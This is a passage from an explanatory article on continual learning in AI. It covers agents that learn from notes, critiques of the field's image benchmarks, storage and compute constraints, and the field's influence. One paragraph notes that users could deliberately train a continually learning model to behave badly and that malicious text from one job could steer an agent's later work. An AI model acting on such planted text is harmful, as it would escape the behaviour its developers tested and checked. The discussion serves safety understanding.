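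But those were standard machine-learning problems, which a stronger model already knows a lot about. Training on public data cannot teach a model what the columns in a private database mean. On Continual Learning Bench, which tests this kind of knowledge, the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from its history than Sonnet 4.6 did (19.5% against 25.4%). Scaling can also make a model better at using notes, as the board game suggests, and that may be the correct version of Lambert's argument. The model would still depend on its notes, though, which fits poorly with the big-world argument that a good learner must keep changing itself.

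Douglas's prediction had not come true by early December 2026. In late October, Google Research still described deployed models as largely static, and the November study found little improvement in most agents' final results. If "satisfying" only requires a model that gets better at a task as it practises, the newest models come close in one game. Showing that they carry what they learn from one kind of work to another over months takes much more.

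Solving the problem would create a new one for safety testing. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that machine learning students are taught to keep training and testing strictly apart. A model that keeps learning after release breaks that rule, so "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". Her point is strongest for models that change their weights, because the model in use would differ from the one developers tested. Users could also deliberately train such a model to behave badly.

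Freezing the weights doesn't remove the risk entirely, because an agent that keeps files and notes behaves differently after a hundred jobs than it did in testing. Qin and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious text from one job could influence later ones, though they didn't test this. One safety advantage of notes is that people can read them, delete them and restore the agent its developers tested.

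## 2018 to 2026: is continual learning research insular?

The agents described above learn mostly from long inputs and their own notes. This approach draws little on the methods that continual learning researchers spent years comparing on images of digits and small photographs. Critics think the field is partly to blame because it became insular and worked on problems that few people outside it had. They argue that its benchmarks were narrow, that it worked under constraints most users don't face, and that its predictions failed in practice, so few people use its methods.

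### Tests that flattered the methods

Continual learning researchers criticized the field's benchmarks early on. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, proposed five conditions that a test should meet, unless its designers state which ones it does not meet.

1. Later tasks resemble earlier ones closely enough to cause confident mistakes.
2. All tasks share one set of outputs.
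3. Nobody tells the network at test time which task an example belongs to.
4. The network can't freely retrain on old tasks.
5. There are more than two tasks.

They illustrated these with a Mars rover that drives from rock onto loose soil. The rover uses the same motors everywhere, has to drive back to old terrain to practise on it, and may meet many kinds of ground. Permuted MNIST, the test EWC became known for, breaks the first condition, as if someone randomly rewired all the rover's sensors for each new terrain. The scrambled images don't resemble any the network was trained on before, so its predictions on them are uncertain, whereas real new situations often look misleadingly like old ones.

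Farquhar and Gal then tested EWC and variational continual learning (VCL), a related method that stores a probability distribution for each weight, on the five pairs of digits. Both methods did well when each pair had its own outputs, but got only the latest pair right when all the pairs shared one set of outputs. VCL did better when it could also train on 40 stored examples from each task, but the improvement seemed to come entirely from the examples. Replacing the digits with pictures of clothes, which are harder to classify, did not change which methods did best, so a harder dataset doesn't fix a badly designed test. Van de Ven and Tolias confirmed the failure with shared outputs a year later.

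Farquhar and Gal also suggested that weak tests survived because reviewers expected new methods to compete on the tests used in older papers, so researchers had to repeat those tests to get published. This was their impression rather than a measured result, but it describes how a field can become insular without anyone intending it.

The problem persisted at the end of 2025. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) reran many well-known image methods under stricter conditions, including a single pass through the data, the same memory budget for every method, and tasks that mixed categories at random, and many did much worse.

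### Tasks that come back

Most of these tests train the network on each task only once. In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues studied what happens when earlier classes return. They trained networks on sequences of 500 to 1,000 tasks, each made of a few randomly chosen classes, and tested them on all the classes at once. With ten classes and two per task, each class returns every five tasks on average.

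The networks forgot as usual over the first few tasks. But as the sequence continued, their accuracy on handwritten digits rose until most versions matched a network trained on shuffled data. None used replay or a penalty. The most reliable version made two small changes to ordinary training. It dropped momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one, and it did not train the outputs for classes absent from the current task, so training on 8 and 9 no longer pushed down the scores of the other eight digits.

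How much a network retained about a class depended on how often that class returned. The table shows accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks, on 100 classes of photographs that appeared at very different rates.

| How often the class appears | Standard network | 16 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 tasks | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| Once in 10 to 100 tasks | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 tasks | 0.2% | 1.6% |
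| Less than once in 1,000 tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

We can learn little about forgetting from the last row, because most of those classes would appear at most once in the whole sequence. The third row is more worrying. Lesort and colleagues conclude that catastrophic forgetting has a limited effect, but their conclusion holds only for material that returns fairly often. Huang and colleagues later found a similar dependence on frequency when they mixed rare skills into language model pretraining.

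Old material returns in many real settings. A factory robot meets the same objects again, and news stories repeat. Lesort and colleagues used this to reduce the computation needed for replay. They replayed only the classes that return every 10 to 100 tasks, because the network remembers more frequent ones anyway. This added 21% to the computation, compared with 873% for replaying every old class. It also beat random replay with the same amount of computation, though the statistical margin was narrow (p = 0.04 over ten runs). Researchers cannot use a benchmark in which nothing returns to measure how often each class needs replay, so those who relied on such benchmarks had no reason to look for this reduction.

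### Where one task ends and the next begins

The usual forgetting scores depend on how researchers divide the data into tasks. Suppose a network trains on four batches of data, A to D, and scores 90% on each one right after training on it. After B, its accuracy on A is 60%. At the end, it scores 50% on A, 60% on B, 80% on C and 90% on D. If each batch counts as a task, the average forgetting is (40 + 30 + 10)/3, or 26.7 points. If A and B together count as one task and C and D as another, accuracy on the first task falls from 75% to 55%, so forgetting in the same training run is 20 points.

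Korte and colleagues predict this effect whenever training ignores the borders between tasks. But methods such as EWC compute their penalty at the end of each task, so moving a border changes the trained network as well as its score.

In their experiment, a small "student" network learned to copy the outputs of a "teacher" network whose weights drifted along a fixed path. They stopped the teacher at 5, 10 or 50 points on the path and treated each stop as a task. The student always got 10,000 examples in total, so it had 2,000, 1,000 or 200 per task. When the path was divided into more tasks, the student ended up worse on the parts that differed most from the end of the path and better on the parts similar to the end, even those from early in training. Reversing the task order reversed this pattern of errors, and shuffling the tasks removed it.

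This doesn't quite isolate the effect of the borders. The student sees one version of the teacher per task, so going from five tasks to 50 also changes the data. Korte and colleagues cite a cleaner 2026 test by Filat and colleagues, who kept the data, model and computation fixed. Forgetting and backward transfer still changed with the division into tasks.

Korte and colleagues also checked what 14 widely used benchmarks specify. In the standard test with 100 classes of photographs, researchers have used from 2 to 50 classes per task and usually group the classes at random for each run, so two papers reporting results on this test may have used quite different sequences. Only one benchmark, a set of robot tasks called LIBERO, specifies which factors stay fixed and which vary. None changes either how abruptly the data shift or how they repeat while holding the other fixed. So a method that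 beats another on one benchmark may not do so on a different one.

They also defend the simple tests, which split a dataset by class. These tests need little compute and are easy to reproduce, and much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting came from them.

### Beyond sorting pictures into classes

In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025), Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues argue that researchers compare many methods only on learning new classes, which encourages designs that suit that test and little else. They give several examples where popular methods fail.

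One is recognising facial expressions. A common description uses 12 groups of facial muscles, each either active or not, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. iCaRL, which stores typical examples of each class, would have to treat each combination as a class. With 32 muscle groups, the number of combinations would be 4.3 billion, probably far more than the number of pictures in the dataset.

In another example, a robot arm must keep its hand on the surface of an imaginary sphere to avoid a collision. EWC keeps the weights close to their old values, but even a small change in the weights could move the hand off the surface and risk a collision.

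The third example is a robot that pushes boxes whose contents are unevenly distributed. The centre of mass can be anywhere in the box, so there are no separate tasks to protect. If the robot starts pushing different boxes, it should change its behaviour a lot for some weight distributions and very little for others. In some cases, forgetting part of its old behaviour would improve its performance.

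Mitchell and colleagues argue from worked examples rather than experiments. The examples show that these methods don't transfer without changes, though adapted versions might work.

Behdin and colleagues describe the lack of suitable benchmarks as one of the main barriers to research on continual reinforcement learning. Most current tests take an existing game or simulation and change its physics, its rewards or the task. Behdin and colleagues would prefer a simulated world so rich that a larger agent would always do better, so every agent would have to keep learning.

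Benchmarks have become broader since 2025. Besides the agent tests described earlier, Qin and colleagues list one in which agents forecast world events as news arrives and another in which they fix a software project's issues in sequence. The criticism that benchmarks are narrow therefore applies much more strongly to the image research of 2017 to 2023 than to recent work on agents.

### Cheap storage and expensive training

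Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence about the constraints the field places on its methods. In *Continual Learning*, they searched the titles of papers at four major conferences in 2022 and 2023 for words such as "continual" and "forgetting", and randomly sampled up to 20 papers from each conference. All but three of the 77 sampled papers limited how much old data a method could store, and most stored no raw examples. More than half never mentioned how much computation a method needed.

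For most users these priorities are backwards. Verwimp and colleagues cite an estimate that storing ImageNet costs 66 cents a month, while training a network on it once costs about $500. One training run therefore costs about as much as 63 years of storage.

Two of the four conferences in the sample specialise in computer vision and none in language. The search found only papers that describe themselves as continual learning, so it missed work on the same problem under other names. The sample also predates most of the work on language models described in earlier sections. The charge of insularity is roughly about the field that calls itself continual learning, which the sample does cover, but that field's habits may have changed since.

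One of the three exceptions was Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), who reversed the usual constraints in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* by letting every method store all the old data and limiting computation instead. A network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had to learn 1,000 more while keeping the old ones. New images arrived in 20 steps of 60,000, and at each step a method could make 400 updates with 1,500 images each, enough to train on only a quarter to a half of the stored images.

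Methods that needed more computation per update got fewer updates. The baseline, which trained on examples drawn at random and equally from each class, got all 400. Distillation methods got only 267, because distillation, the approach behind learning without forgetting, needs an additional pass through the old network for each example. Methods that search the stored data for the most useful examples got 200. A third test used photographs of landmarks in the order people uploaded them.

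| Test | Random replay | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new classes, mixed together | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| 1,000 new classes, a few at a time | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Landmarks in order of upload | 35.7% | 26.4% |

No method, including those that correct the network's output layer, consistently beat random replay. The results held when the data arrived in 50 or 200 steps instead of 20. Training only on the newest images made the network forget the original classes completely, so some form of replay was essential.

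Distillation was only about a point behind on the first two tests. On the landmarks, the gap was 11.4 points when the baseline could make 40 updates per step and 3.9 points when it could make 400, so distillation might catch up with enough computation. Many of the losing methods were also designed for small buffers, but this experiment did not limit buffer size. The winning baseline was rehearsal, which psychologists already knew to be reliable in the 1990s, so the experiment is evidence against a decade of refinements more than against the field's basic idea.

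### Where storage really is scarce

The usual constraint has practical uses. A small device may have room for a trained network but not for its training data, and in very small devices reading and writing memory can take up to 99% of the energy. Verwimp and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that sent pictures of people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for labelling and training. Training on the robot itself would have kept the pictures private, but because homes differ, the robot would have to adapt to one home without forgetting how to recognise objects in general.

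Privacy rules can also make old data unavailable. Farquhar and Gal describe a hospital that refines a diagnostic system built at another hospital, whose patient records are not allowed to leave the building. The hospital refining the system therefore has no old data to replay, however cheap storage is.

Privacy is a weaker argument for continual learning when the same organisation holds both the data and the network. Verwimp and colleagues point out that people can sometimes recover training data from a trained model, so deleting the files doesn't remove the information. If a court orders a company to remove someone's data, the company may have to retrain from scratch, in which case continual learning doesn't help.

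Verwimp and colleagues examined five areas in which systems need to keep learning: correcting facts in a model, personalising it, learning on devices, making retraining cheaper and reinforcement learning. Memory was inherently tight only in learning on devices. Reinforcement learning systems often store millions of past steps, because gathering experience takes far more resources than storing it, and their designers worry more about which steps to replay than about storage. Limited storage is a real problem in a few settings, but the count suggests that nearly the whole field was working on it.

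### Whether the field's predictions failed

Continual learning experiments led many people to expect that a network trained in stages would lose most of what it had learned. Most of the published language models that Harmon and colleagues compared lost far less. Lesort and colleagues' results on small networks help explain the difference. Developers train language models on mixed data that keeps bringing old skills back, which continual learning tests did not allow.

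Andrew Lampinen goes further in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, arguing that the field focused on "what in retrospect turned out to be the wrong problems". He mainly objects that researchers trained small models on many tasks. When EWC appeared in 2016, nobody had a language model with billions of weights to test, but that excuse was weaker by 2022, when the first of Verwimp and colleagues' conference papers came out.

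Some of the field's best-known researchers now say similar things. In October 2025, 23 of them met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss continual learning for large pretrained models. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues) summarises the talks. Christopher Kanan of the University of Rochester argued that "minimizing forgetting is the wrong goal". He would instead maximise, per unit of computation, the abilities a model keeps and how much they help later learning. Antonio Carta of the University of Pisa called his talk "The Myth of Catastrophic Forgetting" and discussed how the field's set-ups had shaped its methods.

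Kanan's goal still accounts for forgetting, since a model that loses its abilities retains less competence. He objects to counting the losses while ignoring the resources needed to prevent them and the gains from new learning. On that reading, he is criticizing the same practice that Prabhu and colleagues challenged with their experiment.

Other speakers gave reasons not to dismiss forgetting. Gido van de Ven presented Hess and colleagues' finding that forgetting also damages a network's internal features. Joost van de Weijer reported catastrophic forgetting in image generators after updates that changed the weights only slightly. Language models trained on narrow data, such as OpenMath2, also forget. The field misjudged how much forgetting training on broad data would cause, but it was right that forgetting can be severe when the new data are narrow.

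Some continual learning methods also work on larger problems. Darshan Patil of the Mila institute in Montreal reported that several of them beat plain continued pretraining on protein language models, which learn from databases that biologists keep updating. Tinne Tuytelaars of KU Leuven reported that, when all the old data is available, one method trained twice as fast as repeated joint training, with similar or better accuracy.

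### How much of it people use

Developers use some of the field's ideas. DeepSeek used replay when it trained its V2 model further. Lampinen notes that developers use methods that change only a few of the weights, and that they often penalise KL divergence from the original model during reinforcement learning, which resembles learning without forgetting. Lampinen doesn't list EWC's importance weights or GEM's projections among current practices.

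The resemblance doesn't prove that developers got these ideas from continual learning research. Reinforcement learning researchers were already replaying stored experience in 1992, before Robins introduced pseudorehearsal. An engineer could also easily think of mixing in old data without reading any of this literature.

Both the claim that outsiders ignore continual learning research and the reply that they use it rest on impressions. Verwimp and colleagues counted the assumptions that papers made but not the papers' readers, and neither Lampinen nor Kanan gives citation figures. A study of who cites the field's papers would help to settle how far its influence reaches.

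### Critics inside the field

Most of the criticism comes from people who work on continual learning. Prabhu led the GDumb study. Verwimp and colleagues' paper grew out of a 2023 Dagstuhl seminar, and nine of the paper's 20 authors attended the 2025 seminar. Tuytelaars and van de Ven helped to set the field's standard tests, and in a paper with Mitchell and colleagues they ask researchers to move beyond those tests.

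The field isn't closed to criticism, as its researchers publish attacks on their own benchmarks. At the 2025 meeting, the working group on benchmarks judged current ones "often artificial and insufficient", two years after Verwimp and colleagues had asked for better-justified assumptions. But the guest list suggests that the field is distant from the companies that build the largest models. Of the 23 participants, 21 worked at universities or research institutes, one at Microsoft Research and one at Toyota. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

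Money is part of the reason. Prabhu and colleagues' whole comparison took a little over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, or about 63 days. By 2023, training a single large model could take more than 10,000 days of processor time, roughly 160 times as much. Measuring what a large model has forgotten can cost more than the fine-tuning that caused the forgetting.

That explains why academics used small networks, but not why they left out how much compute their methods used, which anyone can report. It also doesn't explain the field's other reporting problems. *Online Continual Learning* (2025), a systematic review of methods that learn from a stream, found that only 20% of the papers it examined linked to their code, and that some papers used different names for the same metric. People outside the field who wanted to try a method would often have had to write the code themselves.

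An early criticism came from a blogger who had recently been an intern at Facebook's AI research lab. The undated post *Too early for continual learning* called the field's tests "a bit contrived" and compared the field's position with that of memory networks, a popular type of model that the blogger thought may have fallen out of favour because the benchmark tasks didn't require memory. The blogger expected continual learning to come back once there were capable agents built on deep learning. Interest has since returned largely through work on such agents, and the newer benchmarks give them tasks that they can do better if they remember earlier ones.
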